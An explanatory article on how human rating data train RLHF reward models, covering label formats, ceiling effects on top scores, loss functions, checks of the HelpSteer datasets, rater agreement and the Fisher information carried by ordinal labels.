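# How much human rating data can teach a reward model, and what to do when scores cluster at the top

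## How human ratings become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to the outputs of another model, called the policy. People judge a sample of outputs, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and its scores then steer the policy's training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear.

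A reward model learns about quality mainly from its labels. When most outputs are good and raters give most of them the top mark, the labels provide little information about which good outputs are better. The amount they provide depends first on the form of the label.

### One prompt, two good answers

In an invented example, a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter. Answer A explains that starch in the crumb recrystallises fastest just above freezing, so the loaf hardens even though it has not dried out. Answer B gives the same explanation and adds that freezing the loaf nearly stops this process and toasting partly reverses it. Both are correct and easy to read. Most people who saw the two together would pick B, though some would object that the user didn't ask for the tips.

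In the first label format, a rater looks at one answer at a time and gives it a rating on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. Here the rater gives both A and B a 5, so the data show that the rater thinks highly of both answers but not that B is better.

Thumbs and reactions are binary feedback, a yes/no label on one output. Both answers get a thumbs up. Thumbs lose everything the ratings lost and also the difference between a 5 and a 4, since a rater would probably give a thumbs up to a merely decent answer too. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, note that thumbs can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, and that a few of them quickly show whether an item is any good.

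In a comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The label records "B over A", which the other formats missed. It doesn't record how good either answer is, so two bad answers could produce the same label if B were slightly less bad. It also doesn't record how much better B is, unless the rater states a preference strength. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says that in practice almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

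Equal ratings do hide preferences in real data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale and then chose between them. When the two helpfulness ratings were equal, the annotators still leaned consistently one way in 45.5% of cases. That figure probably overstates how much comparisons reveal. The annotators could not call a tie, and each pair's final preference averaged only the three most similar votes, so luck must account for some of the agreement. Three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time, and choosing the three most similar votes out of four or five makes agreement more likely.

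### Latent quality, noise and thresholds

The standard statistical picture behind all three formats is a number line. Each answer has a latent quality, an unobserved number that stands for how good it is. A rater perceives that number with some noise (haste, mood, taste) and reports a category according to where the perceived value falls among a set of thresholds. The model, as Wieditz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *A Brief Introduction on Latent Variable Based Ordinal Regression Models*, set it out for survey answers, comes to this for a single rated output:

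S = q + ε, and the rating is k whenever t(k−1) < S ≤ t(k)

Here q is the latent quality, ε the noise, S the value that the rater perceives, and t(1) to t(4) the four thresholds that cut the line into five ratings. The end points t(0) and t(5) lie at minus and plus infinity. With invented numbers for the two bread answers:

```
      1           2           3           4                 5
------------|-----------|-----------|-----------|-------A-------B------->
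          -3.0        -1.5         0.0         1.5     2.5     3.5
```

The top row shows the ratings, the vertical bars are the thresholds, and A and B mark the latent qualities of the two answers. The even spacing is only for convenience. An ordinal scale gives the order of its categories but not the distances between them, as *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* points out, so the step from 4 to 5 may be much smaller than the step from 3 to 4. Thresholds may also differ between raters. Goldberger and Rudi warn that a thumbs up can mean different things to different evaluators.

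If the noise follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal, the chance that an answer gets a 5 is σ(q − 1.5), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. That gives 73% for A and 88% for B. Thumbs ratings are a scale with a single threshold. With that threshold at 0.0, the chances of a thumbs up are 92% for A and 97% for B. For comparisons, the usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers B to A is σ of B's score minus A's, which here is σ(1), or 73%. The table shows what we could learn about the order of A and B from one label per answer or from one comparison.

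| Label format | B ahead | A ahead | No order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 24.4% | 9.3% | 66.3% |
| Thumbs up or down | 7.4% | 2.7% | 89.9% |
| Comparison | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |

In this example, the comparison is no more reliable than the ratings. The two ratings seldom differ, but when they do, they favour B about 72% of the time, almost exactly the comparison's rate. The 73% for comparisons also depends on the convenient assumption that noise is added once, to the difference between the answers. If noise is added separately to each answer, as in the other two rows, the rate drops to 66%. Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label lets us estimate an unknown quantity, allows the same kind of calculation for any thresholds and any pair of answers.

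### Past the last threshold

Every output with a perceived value above 1.5 gets the highest rating, so the ratings don't distinguish among these outputs. This is called a ceiling effect.

Averaging over many raters recovers some of what a single rating loses. A's mean rating would settle at 4.63 and B's at 4.84, a gap of 0.21. Two answers equally far apart in the middle of the scale, at −0.5 and 0.5, would average 3.15 and 3.74, a gap of 0.59. So a given difference in quality produces a rating gap about a third as large at the top of the scale as in the middle. The gap at the top exists only because raters are noisy. Without noise, every rater with these thresholds would give both answers a 5, and a thousand raters would reveal no more than one. According to *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025), even without noise, rounding quality into a few categories means that a fine-grained ranking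 takes more data to learn from ratings than from comparisons.

Censoring means recording only that a value lies beyond a limit, without recording how far beyond. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, describe a score with a maximum of b in these terms (the same happens in reverse at the minimum):

y = y* if y* < b, and y = b if y* ≥ b

where y* is the true score and y the recorded one. For the bread answers, a 5 means "somewhere above 1.5". *Distorted correlations among censored data* has a school example: an easy maths test gives full marks both to pupils who know only this year's material and to pupils who know next year's as well. Censored values stay in the data, with the limit standing in for them. In truncation, which *Robustness of statistical methods* distinguishes from censoring, the values beyond the limit drop out altogether.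 An analyst who deletes every answer with a 5 has swapped the first problem for the second.

Scores can cluster at 5 without a ceiling effect. Wang and Li use the term only when the true value is higher than the top score, and sometimes the top score is accurate. If the prompt had been "What is seven times eight?", two replies of "56" would both deserve a 5, and a finer scale would not separate them.

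### Three losses

A typical reward model is a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by a small one that outputs a single score, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the dataset, where the loss measures how badly the scores fit the labels. Each label format has its own basic loss.

For ratings it is squared error:

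L = (r(x, y) − z)²

where z is the rating. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained reward models this way on 0-to-4 ratings of helpfulness, correctness and three other attributes. With both bread answers rated 5, the loss reaches zero only when both scores are exactly 5. Suppose the model scored B at 5.4 and A at 5. The order would be right, and the loss on B would be 0.16 instead of zero. Squared error treats the top category as an exact value, which under censoring it is not, and it treats the steps between categories as equal.

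For yes/no labels the usual choice is binary cross-entropy:

L = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)], with p = σ(r(x, y))

Here z is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, p is the predicted chance of a thumbs up, and log is the natural logarithm. Lambert's textbook gives this formula for answers marked correct or incorrect, and it works equally well for thumbs. The threshold model leads to the same formula when the scale has only two categories, because Wieditz and colleagues show that its logistic version then reduces to ordinary logistic regression. The loss for a thumbs up is 0.08 at a score of 2.5 and 0.03 at a score of 3.5. Each thumbs up pushes its answer's score upwards, and the push weakens as the score rises but never stops. If A and B each get a thumbs up, those two ratings don't rank B above A.

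For comparisons the Bradley-Terry loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer that the rater preferred and y_l the other one. The formula descends from a simpler one, which Lambert also gives. Each item i has a positive strength p_i, and it beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Set each strength to e raised to the item's score, divide top and bottom by the winner's strength, and the logistic function of the score difference appears. With B preferred, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when B leads by one point, and 1.31 when A does. So the label "B over A" pulls the scores apart even when both answers are excellent, which the other two losses cannot do with identical labels.

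Pairwise comparisons can identify only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes. If the scores of A and B move from 2.5 and 3.5 to 102.5 and 103.5, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the loss. The shift can vary from prompt to prompt. *HelpSteer2* writes it as r′ = r + f(x), where f is any function of the prompt, and concludes that Bradley-Terry scores can be compared only between responses to the same prompt. An answer about bread that scores 3 may be worse than an answer about tax that scores 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model trained on comparisons by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream behaviour, and advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

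Ratings record an absolute level of quality, so a pair of answers rated 5 and 5 can be distinguished from a pair rated 1 and 1. That level is only as stable as the raters' thresholds. In the threshold model, shifting every threshold and every latent quality by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a more lenient rater and a better batch of answers can produce the same distribution of ratings.

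Squared error can still do better than Bradley-Terry. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares models trained on ratings and on pairwise preferences for the same responses. It tests them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A model trained with squared error on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0%, and one trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5%. In the category that compares good responses with great ones, they scored 84.2% and 80.3%, respectively. But the mean helpfulness rating in that dataset was only 2.87 out of 4, so the result may not hold for data where most responses already have the maximum rating.

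### From scores to a policy

The trained reward model scores fresh outputs from the policy, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give the ideal solution: multiply each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, a one-point lead for B multiplies its odds against A by about 7.4, while equal scores leave the odds where they were. (A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels in the rescaling, so the open zero of Bradley-Terry scores does no harm at this step.)

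As a policy improves, more of its outputs get top marks from raters, and the reward model has to rank those outputs against each other. In the idealised model of Zhang and colleagues, a reward model that reverses the order of the best responses can look acceptable while the policy stays close to its starting point, but the policy's win rate collapses as the policy moves further away. With a reward model that ranks the top tenth of responses correctly and misgrades the rest, the policy comes close to the best achievable win rate once it has moved a moderate distance.

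## Checking where a dataset's scores pile up

Six checks, in order of effort, will find a pile-up: a histogram of each attribute's scores, the share of scores at the maximum, the spread of the scores, the share of same-prompt response pairs with equal scores, a histogram for each rater, and the agreement between raters. The first four need only the scores, but the last two also require knowing who gave each one, so anyone collecting ratings should keep the raters' identifiers.

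NVIDIA's public datasets HelpSteer (2023) and HelpSteer2 (2024) are good for practicing this check because raters scored the same five attributes on the same 0-to-4 scale in both. Far stronger models have since replaced the ones that wrote the responses, so the figures don't describe current models.

### How NVIDIA collected the ratings

In *HELPSTEER*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) used one model to write four responses to each of 10,459 prompts. Many prompts came with a long text to summarise, rewrite or search. About 200 raters in the US scored the responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They had first passed an English test and a training course that ended with 35 practice responses. Each response had one rater, who scored it without comparing it with the others. After filtering, 37,120 rated responses remained.

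For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues kept the rating scale but changed nearly everything else. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. Each prompt got two responses from different sources, mostly NVIDIA models of several sizes and generations, plus a few human writers. At least three raters from a pool of about 1,000 scored each response, rating the two responses to a prompt one after the other. If the first three raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored the response. The final dataset has 21,362 rated responses.

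| Attribute | Mean, HelpSteer | Mean, HelpSteer2 | Standard deviation, HelpSteer | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 | 0.98 | 1.27 | – | – |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
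| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

### Histograms and the share at the maximum

Each attribute needs its own histogram, because averaging all five hides a pile-up in one. Scores may be piling up if the tallest bar is at the top of the scale and the bars get shorter as scores decrease.

Sometimes only a mean and a standard deviation are available. If the scores are whole numbers, these two figures still limit how many scores can be at the maximum. Let d be the number of points that a response falls short of 4. For any response below the maximum, d is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so (d − 1)(d − 2) is never negative and (d − 1)(d − 4) is never positive. Summing both expressions over those responses and dividing by the size of the dataset gives

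(3m − v)/2 ≤ share below the maximum ≤ (5m − v)/4

where m is the mean of d over the whole dataset and v the mean of d². For coherence in HelpSteer2, m is 0.361 and v is 0.551 (the variance plus m²). Between 27% and 31% of responses must then be below 4, so between 69% and 73% have the top score. The same calculation for the original HelpSteer gives 39% to 49%. Helpfulness in HelpSteer2 could have anything from 31% to 54% at the top. (The upper figure there comes from (d − 2)(d − 3), which is also never negative and gives a tighter limit.) If the final HelpSteer2 scores were unrounded averages over several raters, fewer of them would be exactly 4.

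The square of the share of scores at the maximum is the chance that two outputs picked at random both have the top score, which leaves no information about which is better. This happens for a quarter of pairs when half of all scores are at the maximum, about half of pairs when 70% are, and 81% of pairs when 90% are. The square is a helpful guide, though no particular share marks the point where a dataset becomes useless.

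### Spread

A small standard deviation is a warning when the mean is close to the end of the scale, and the two usually go together. On a 0-to-4 scale with mean M, the standard deviation can't exceed √(M(4 − M)), which is 1.52 for coherence in HelpSteer and 1.15 in HelpSteer2. The actual standard deviations, 0.77 and 0.65, are 51% and 57% of those limits. The fall between the two datasets is therefore expected from the rise in the mean, and it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence that scores pile up at the top.

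Some evidence suggests that a narrow spread makes scores less useful, though it comes from language models rating themselves. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), 37.3% of the models' confidence ratings were 10 out of 10. The confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better on tasks where they varied more (a rank correlation of 0.32 across tasks). But the models' ratings of their own effort stayed informative even on tasks where they varied little, so a small spread is a reason to look further but doesn't prove that the scores are worthless.

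The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of coherence scores, since most responses were now coherent. Multiplying the correlation by the ratio of helpfulness's standard deviation to coherence's gives the slope, the difference in helpfulness that goes with a one-point difference in coherence. The slope rose from 0.81 to 0.97, so the lower correlation doesn't mean that raters had stopped caring about coherence. An incoherent response was at least as bad for helpfulness as before, but there were fewer of them. A falling correlation also isn't a reliable sign of a ceiling, because verbosity's correlation with helpfulness fell even further, though its mean score was exactly in the middle of the scale.

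Helpfulness scores were already widely spread, and the spread grew. The wider range of models probably contributed. Wang and colleagues deliberately varied the size and training of their models, and they generated some responses by asking a model for answers with randomly chosen levels of each attribute.

### Scores that cluster elsewhere

A dataset's mean and standard deviation can look normal even when most of its scores are at the ends of the scale. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) rated questions that peer reviewers or language models had asked about scientific papers. In a pilot, they used a 1-to-5 scale for three attributes: how much thought the question demands, whether it cites evidence from the paper, and whether it engages with the paper's content. A quarter of the way through the annotation, over 85% of the ratings were 1 or 5. If such ratings were split evenly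 between the two ends, the mean would be near 3 and the standard deviation near 1.9, close to the largest possible value of 2. The team, who did the rating themselves, switched to yes/no labels. That was reasonable for their data because they had hardly used the middle of the scale, but it doesn't help with ranking the questions that got a 5.

For RichHF-18K, Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, had three people rate each of about 18,000 generated images from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. The scores have a much more convenient distribution, roughly bell-shaped, with slightly more images at the maximum for plausibility and match to the prompt. Only about 10% of the images in the source collection were free of visual flaws, so there was plenty of room for the images to differ. Raters also had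 to mark the flaws on each image before rating it, which may have made them less generous.

These histograms show averages over three raters, and averaging can produce a hump at scores that no rater gave. If three raters each chose between 1 and 5 by tossing a coin, the averages would be 1, 2.33, 3.67 and 5, with shares of 12.5%, 37.5%, 37.5% and 12.5%. That looks bell-shaped even though nobody gave a rating between 1 and 5. Liang and colleagues' data rules this out, because the three raters were within one point of each other on about 85% of images. For a new dataset, it's safest to plot the individual ratings before the averages.

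### Pairs with equal scores

A reward model has to rank outputs for the same prompt, so it needs scores that differ within prompts. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts with two answers each. Both answers get a 5 on the 50 easy prompts and a 2 on the 50 hard ones. The standard deviation across all scores is large, at 1.5, but the two answers to each prompt have the same score, so the data only show which prompts were hard.

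Counting the tied pairs of responses to the same prompt at each score shows where the scores pile up. Many ties at the maximum suggest a ceiling. Ties in the middle of the scale have other causes, such as categories that are too broad.

HelpSteer2 has more ties than you would expect from its wide spread of helpfulness scores. When Wang and colleagues built preference pairs from the training set, they discarded pairs with equal helpfulness and kept 7,221. The training set had about 10,147 pairs (95% of 10,681), so about 29% were tied. The share of ties must be higher for coherence. Because 69% to 73% of coherence scores are at the maximum, between 47% and 54% of pairs would be tied at 4 even if the two scores in each pair were independent, and a shared prompt makes equal scores more likely.

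If you already know which response in each pair is better, a stricter version of this check is to count how often that response has the higher rating. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) applies it to language models that rate one response at a time. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B gave the better response a higher rating in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%. Most of the responses looked good in isolation, so the ratings bunched near the top and tied. Human raters may well do better than these models, but the same calculation works for their ratings.

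### One rater at a time

In a histogram of a whole dataset, a lenient rater and a strict rater can together produce the same shape as two raters who both use the full scale. It's therefore worth plotting each rater's scores separately, or at least listing each rater's share of top scores.

The share of top scores will vary somewhat between raters by chance. HelpSteer2 averaged 3.41 raters per response, or about 73 responses for each of its 1,000 raters. If every rater had the same underlying 70% rate of giving the top score, their observed shares would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/73), or 5.4 percentage points. About 95% of raters would fall between 59% and 81%, leaving around 50 outside that range. A rater with 98% top scores is therefore a warning sign, and so is having far more than 5% of raters outside the range.

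Screening raters by how often they agree with others may not catch a rater who gives every response the same score. When 70% of responses get a 4, a rater who always gives a 4 will match another rater's score about 70% of the time. A careful rater who notices small differences may match less often and seem less reliable. Quality control for HelpSteer2 included removing raters who consistently had low agreement with others. Whether such a rule removes the right people depends on how agreement is measured.

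### Agreement and weighted kappa

Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement beyond chance that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In its quadratic form, the one that Wang and colleagues used, it is

κ = 1 − D/E

D is the average squared difference between two raters' ratings of the same output. E is what that average would be if we shuffled each rater's ratings among the outputs, leaving only chance agreement. Because the differences are squared, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The rater who gives a 4 to everything gets 0, because shuffling identical ratings changes nothing.

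If both raters have the same mean and standard deviation s, then E = 2s². This explains why kappa falls when nearly all scores are equal. Suppose two raters score 100 outputs from 1 to 5. They both give a 5 to 90 outputs. On five of the others, the first rater gives a 5 and the second a 4, and on the last five the reverse. They agree on 90% of outputs and differ by one point on the rest, so D is 0.10. But each rater gave a 5 to 95% of outputs, so E is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095. Kappa is therefore −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Now suppose the raters still differ by one point on 10% of outputs, but each uses all five ratings equally often. Then E is 4 and kappa is 0.975.

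In the first case, the two raters never gave a 4 to the same output, so their ratings don't identify which outputs are worse. The low kappa therefore isn't just a flaw in the measure. But it doesn't mean that the raters are careless, and replacing them may not raise it.

In HelpSteer2, coherence ended with a kappa of 0.428, against 0.791 for helpfulness, because the coherence scores had so little spread. The raters were no further apart on coherence than on helpfulness. Rearranging the kappa formula gives D = 2s²(1 − κ), where D is the mean squared difference between two raters' scores and s is the standard deviation of the scores. With the standard deviations of the final scores, D is 0.48 for coherence and 0.67 for helpfulness. If the final scores are averages over three raters, the individual ratings must have varied more, and correcting for that gives about 0.78 for both.

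A low kappa therefore suggests a problem with the raters or the instructions if the scores are widely spread, but if most scores are at the maximum, it is another effect of the pile-up. Reporting D next to kappa lets a reader distinguish the two cases.

### Keeping the raters who agree

Kappa for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after a set of improvements, then to 0.791 after a last round of filtering. The improvements included clarifying the guidelines for unusual cases, having people review each annotation at least twice, removing unreliable raters, and keeping only the three ratings most in agreement when a response had up to five. Wang and colleagues don't say how much each change contributed.

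Keeping only the most similar ratings makes raters look more consistent than they are, as with the preference votes in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Most HelpSteer2 responses had only three raters, so there was nothing to select, but by a rough estimate the effect could still be large. An average of 3.41 raters means that about 20% of responses got two extra raters. On those responses, the highest and lowest of the first three ratings differed by at least three points, so the average squared difference between raters was at least 4.67 (for ratings of 0, 1 and 3, say). These responses would then account for around half of all the squared disagreement behind the initial kappa of 0.465. If the extra raters always made it possible to keep three ratings like 3, 4 and 4, this alone would raise kappa to about 0.7.

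So selection could explain nearly all of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706. I think it explains less than that in practice, because five raters won't always include three who nearly agree, and clearer guidelines probably helped too. The last rise, from 0.706 to 0.791, comes entirely from dropping the roughly 10% of samples whose raters were still more than two points apart on helpfulness.

Deleting noisy labels can still be good for training. Wang and colleagues wanted to give the model a clearer signal of what earns a high score, and their reward models did very well on RewardBench. But 0.791 measures the consistency of the labels that were kept, so it would overstate how well two new raters would agree on a new batch of responses. To estimate that agreement, researchers can compute kappa from the first three ratings of every response, before any selection, or hold back one rater per response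 whose rating plays no part in the filtering.

The newer *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has 40,476 samples and a weighted kappa above 0.8 in every subset. Those figures are for preferences between two responses, so they can't be compared directly with 0.791 or used to extend the trend in coherence ratings.

### Finding the cause

Scores can pile up for at least four reasons: the outputs really are good, the scale is vaguely worded, the raters are lenient, or the prompts are easy. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher coherence scores in HelpSteer2 to stronger models. That's plausible, but comparing HelpSteer2 with HelpSteer can't confirm it, because the prompts, raters, rating procedure and filtering also changed. Small experiments can settle which explanation is right.

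One way to find out whether outputs deserve their top scores is to have an expert try to improve 50 of them. Raters then see both versions of each output, unlabeled and in random order, and choose the better one. If they can't tell which is better, the top score was probably accurate. If they pick the improved version in 33 or more of the 50 pairs, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, the outputs had room for improvement that the scale didn't capture. Raters' preferences between outputs with equal ratings are a cheaper source of the same evidence. Including a few outputs with deliberate damage, such as two swapped paragraphs, also helps check that raters notice.

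The wording of HelpSteer2's coherence scale may explain why coherence scores cluster at the top. A 4 requires a response that is clear and consistent throughout, and a 3 allows one or two confusing places. Any fluent response without contradictions therefore earns the top score, and even a terrible response can come close. In one example from the guidelines, a response tells a user with eczema that their soul may be tainted and that they should seek spiritual guidance. It gets 0 for correctness, 1 for helpfulness and 3 for coherence.

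A random split of the raters can test the wording. Both halves rate the same outputs, but one half uses the old scale and the other uses a new one that describes what an excellent output does beyond avoiding faults. With 200 ratings in each half and about 70% at the maximum under the old wording, a drop of ten percentage points is roughly the smallest worth taking seriously. A drop isn't enough by itself, because the new wording may just have moved the cluster of scores from 4 to 3. The raters should also agree on which outputs lost the top score.

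To measure leniency, all raters can score the same 30 or so outputs, mixed in with their normal work, so that their shares of top scores are comparable. If they each see different outputs, a rater who gives 98% top scores may just have had a good batch. If a few raters account for most of the pile-up, retraining them may be enough, or a model can estimate separate thresholds for each rater. If all of them give top scores to the same outputs, leniency is hard to distinguish from good outputs, so the test with improved versions is needed.

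The simplest way to check whether the prompts are too easy is to run a much weaker model on them and have the same raters score its outputs without knowing the source. If the weak model also gets top scores, the prompts can't separate good models from mediocre ones. If its scores are clearly lower, the prompts aren't the problem. Breaking the results down by prompt also helps, since a dataset may contain a useful minority of hard ones. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid overly easy prompts by having a language model grade each prompt's complexity from 1 to 5, then sampling equally from the first four levels and giving the fifth double weight. Coherence scores still piled up, perhaps because a complicated request is harder to answer correctly but not much harder to answer in clear prose.

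## Calculating how much one label tells

About 70% of the coherence scores in HelpSteer2 are at the maximum, but that figure alone isn't enough to calculate how much information is lost when scores cluster. Entropy and Fisher information can both quantify the loss. Entropy measures how unpredictable a label is, while Fisher information measures how precisely the latent quality of an output can be estimated from its label. The two often give different results, and Fisher information is the one that matters for training a reward model.

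### Entropy and Fisher information

The entropy of a label is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the p are the chances of the possible labels and the sum runs over all of them. The unit is the bit, which is the entropy of a fair coin toss. A rating that is certain to be a 5 has an entropy of zero. A rating that is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 5 has 2.32 bits, the most that a five-point scale allows.

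Fisher information depends on how the chances change. If an output were slightly better, some ratings would become more likely and others less so. The faster the chances change, the more precisely the ratings reveal the quality:

I = Σ (dp/dq)² / p

Here dp/dq is the rate at which the probability p of a label changes as the latent quality q rises. With n independent labels, the standard error of a good estimate of q is about 1/√(nI), so doubling the information per label halves the number of labels needed for the same precision.

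Suppose a rater ignores the outputs and picks a number from 1 to 5 at random. The entropy is at its maximum, but the Fisher information is zero because each rating has a 20% chance however good the output is. Or suppose a careful rater would give a particular output a thumbs up half the time. If that rater tosses a coin for every second output instead of reading it, the entropy stays at one bit, but the Fisher information drops by three quarters because the chance of a thumbs up changes only half as fast with quality.

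In *The number of response categories in ordered response models*, Iannario, Monti and Scalera (2021) measure the information content of a response by −log P, whose average is the entropy. They argue that finer categories raise the entropy and so make estimates more efficient. This works when the new categories divide the latent scale more finely, as theirs do, but not when raters choose between them at random. Suppose a collector split the rating 5 into 5a and 5b and had raters toss a coin to pick one. For an output that gets a 5 in 70% of cases, the split would add 0.7 bits of entropy without providing any more information about the output.

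### The information in one rating

The ordered logit model is the threshold model with logistic noise. If the thresholds are known, the Fisher information of one rating is

I = (1 − Σp³)/3

where the p are the chances of each rating for one given output.

The derivation starts with a rater who reports the perceived value S without rounding it to a category. Let u = σ(S − q). This is the percentile of S among all the values that raters might perceive for this output, so it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For logistic noise, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to q is 2u − 1, and Fisher information is the variance of that slope. The variance of u is 1/12, and doubling u multiplies the variance by four, so the Fisher information of an unrounded observation is 1/3.

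A rating shows only which category S falls in. A category with probability p covers a stretch of length p on the percentile scale, and the rating replaces 2u − 1 with its average over that stretch. This loses the variance within the stretch, p²/3. S falls in the category with probability p, so the average loss from that category is p³/3. Subtracting the losses for all categories from the total variance of 1/3 gives the formula. The share of information that a rating keeps is therefore 1 − Σp³.

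The table applies this to several labels. The last column gives the approximate number of labels needed to estimate the output's quality with a standard error of 0.25, a quarter of the distance between the two bread answers.

| Label on one output | Entropy (bits) | Fisher information | Share kept | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded value | – | 0.333 | 100% | 48 |
| Five ratings, 20% each | 2.32 | 0.320 | 96% | 50 |
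| Yes or no, 50% each | 1.00 | 0.250 | 75% | 64 |
| Five ratings: 2, 3, 7, 18 and 70% | 1.34 | 0.217 | 65% | 74 |
| The same output, top or not | 0.88 | 0.210 | 63% | 76 |
| Top or not, 98% top | 0.14 | 0.020 | 6% | 816 |

The five-point rating with 70% at the top has more entropy than the balanced yes/no label but less Fisher information. The cubes of its category probabilities sum to 0.349, and the top category contributes 0.343 of that. The other four categories divide the remaining 30%, so merging them lowers the share by only two percentage points. Even infinitely many categories below the top couldn't raise the share above 65.7%. Adding a threshold that split the top category into two categories of 35% each would raise it to 91%.

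With the thresholds from the earlier diagram, a rating of the bread answers keeps 60% of the information about A and 32% of the information about B. A thumbs up or down keeps 21% for A and 9% for B. Both kinds of label provide less information about B, the better answer.

### Why the overall histogram misleads

The formula uses the chances for one output, but a dataset's histogram combines many outputs. Suppose half of the outputs in a dataset get the top score 98% of the time and the other half 42% of the time. Then 70% of all scores are at the top, and putting 70% into the formula for a top-or-not label gives 63%. The true shares are 6% for the better half and 73% for the worse half, which average 39%. The histogram always overstates the information unless all outputs have the same chances. This is because the cube curves upwards, so averaging the chances before cubing them makes the sum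 too small.

The error from averaging is small when outputs are similar. The University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data* plans a medical trial in which doctors rate patients on a four-point scale. It averages each rating's probability across the treated and untreated groups, and its software reports that the scale is 0.857 as efficient as a continuous measurement. This equals 1 − Σp³, where the p's are the averaged probabilities. Calculating the efficiency separately gives 0.86 for one group and 0.84 for the other, so averaging overstates it by less than 0.01.

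Cutting a rating scale in two loses much more information when outputs vary widely. In the simplest model that Iannario and colleagues study, the latent value depends strongly on one normally distributed variable, and cutting a ten-point scale in the middle multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 2.18. The formula applied to the overall histogram would predict only about 1.3, since half the labels fall on each side of the cut. The increase is larger than that because many cases are far from the cut and would get the same label almost regardless of small differences. In their most complicated model, the variance grows by a factor of 5.9.

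Having at least three raters per output avoids the problem, because Σp³ is the chance that three independent raters all give the same rating. The average share of information that ratings keep is therefore the proportion of outputs on which three raters don't all agree. If 400 of 1,000 outputs get three identical ratings, the ratings keep about 60% of the information, give or take three percentage points. A collector can do the same count for the newest model's outputs alone, where a ceiling is most likely.

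This count needs three ratings that nobody has selected for agreement, from raters with similar thresholds. It measures only the information lost by rounding, relative to an unrounded judgement with the same noise. Three raters who choose at random from five ratings disagree 96% of the time, even though their labels are worthless. The count should therefore be paired with evidence that raters are paying attention, such as their scores on deliberately damaged outputs.

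### The cost of cutting a scale in two

Statisticians call the reduction of a scale to two categories dichotomising, and they have studied its cost for decades, mostly with normal noise. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, considers two correlated variables that follow normal distributions. If an analyst splits one of them at the mean, it explains only 2/π, or 63.7%, as much of the variation in the other as before. (The abstract has 0.647, apparently a misprint.) For a split elsewhere, the share is

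h² / (p(1 − p))

where p is the proportion on one side of the split and h is the height of the normal curve there. The same expression gives the share of Fisher information that a yes/no label keeps when a rater's noise is normal.

| Larger category | Share kept, normal noise | Share kept, logistic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 75% |
| 69% | 58% | 64% |
| 84% | 44% | 40% |
| 93% | 27% | 19% |
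| 98% | 12% | 6% |

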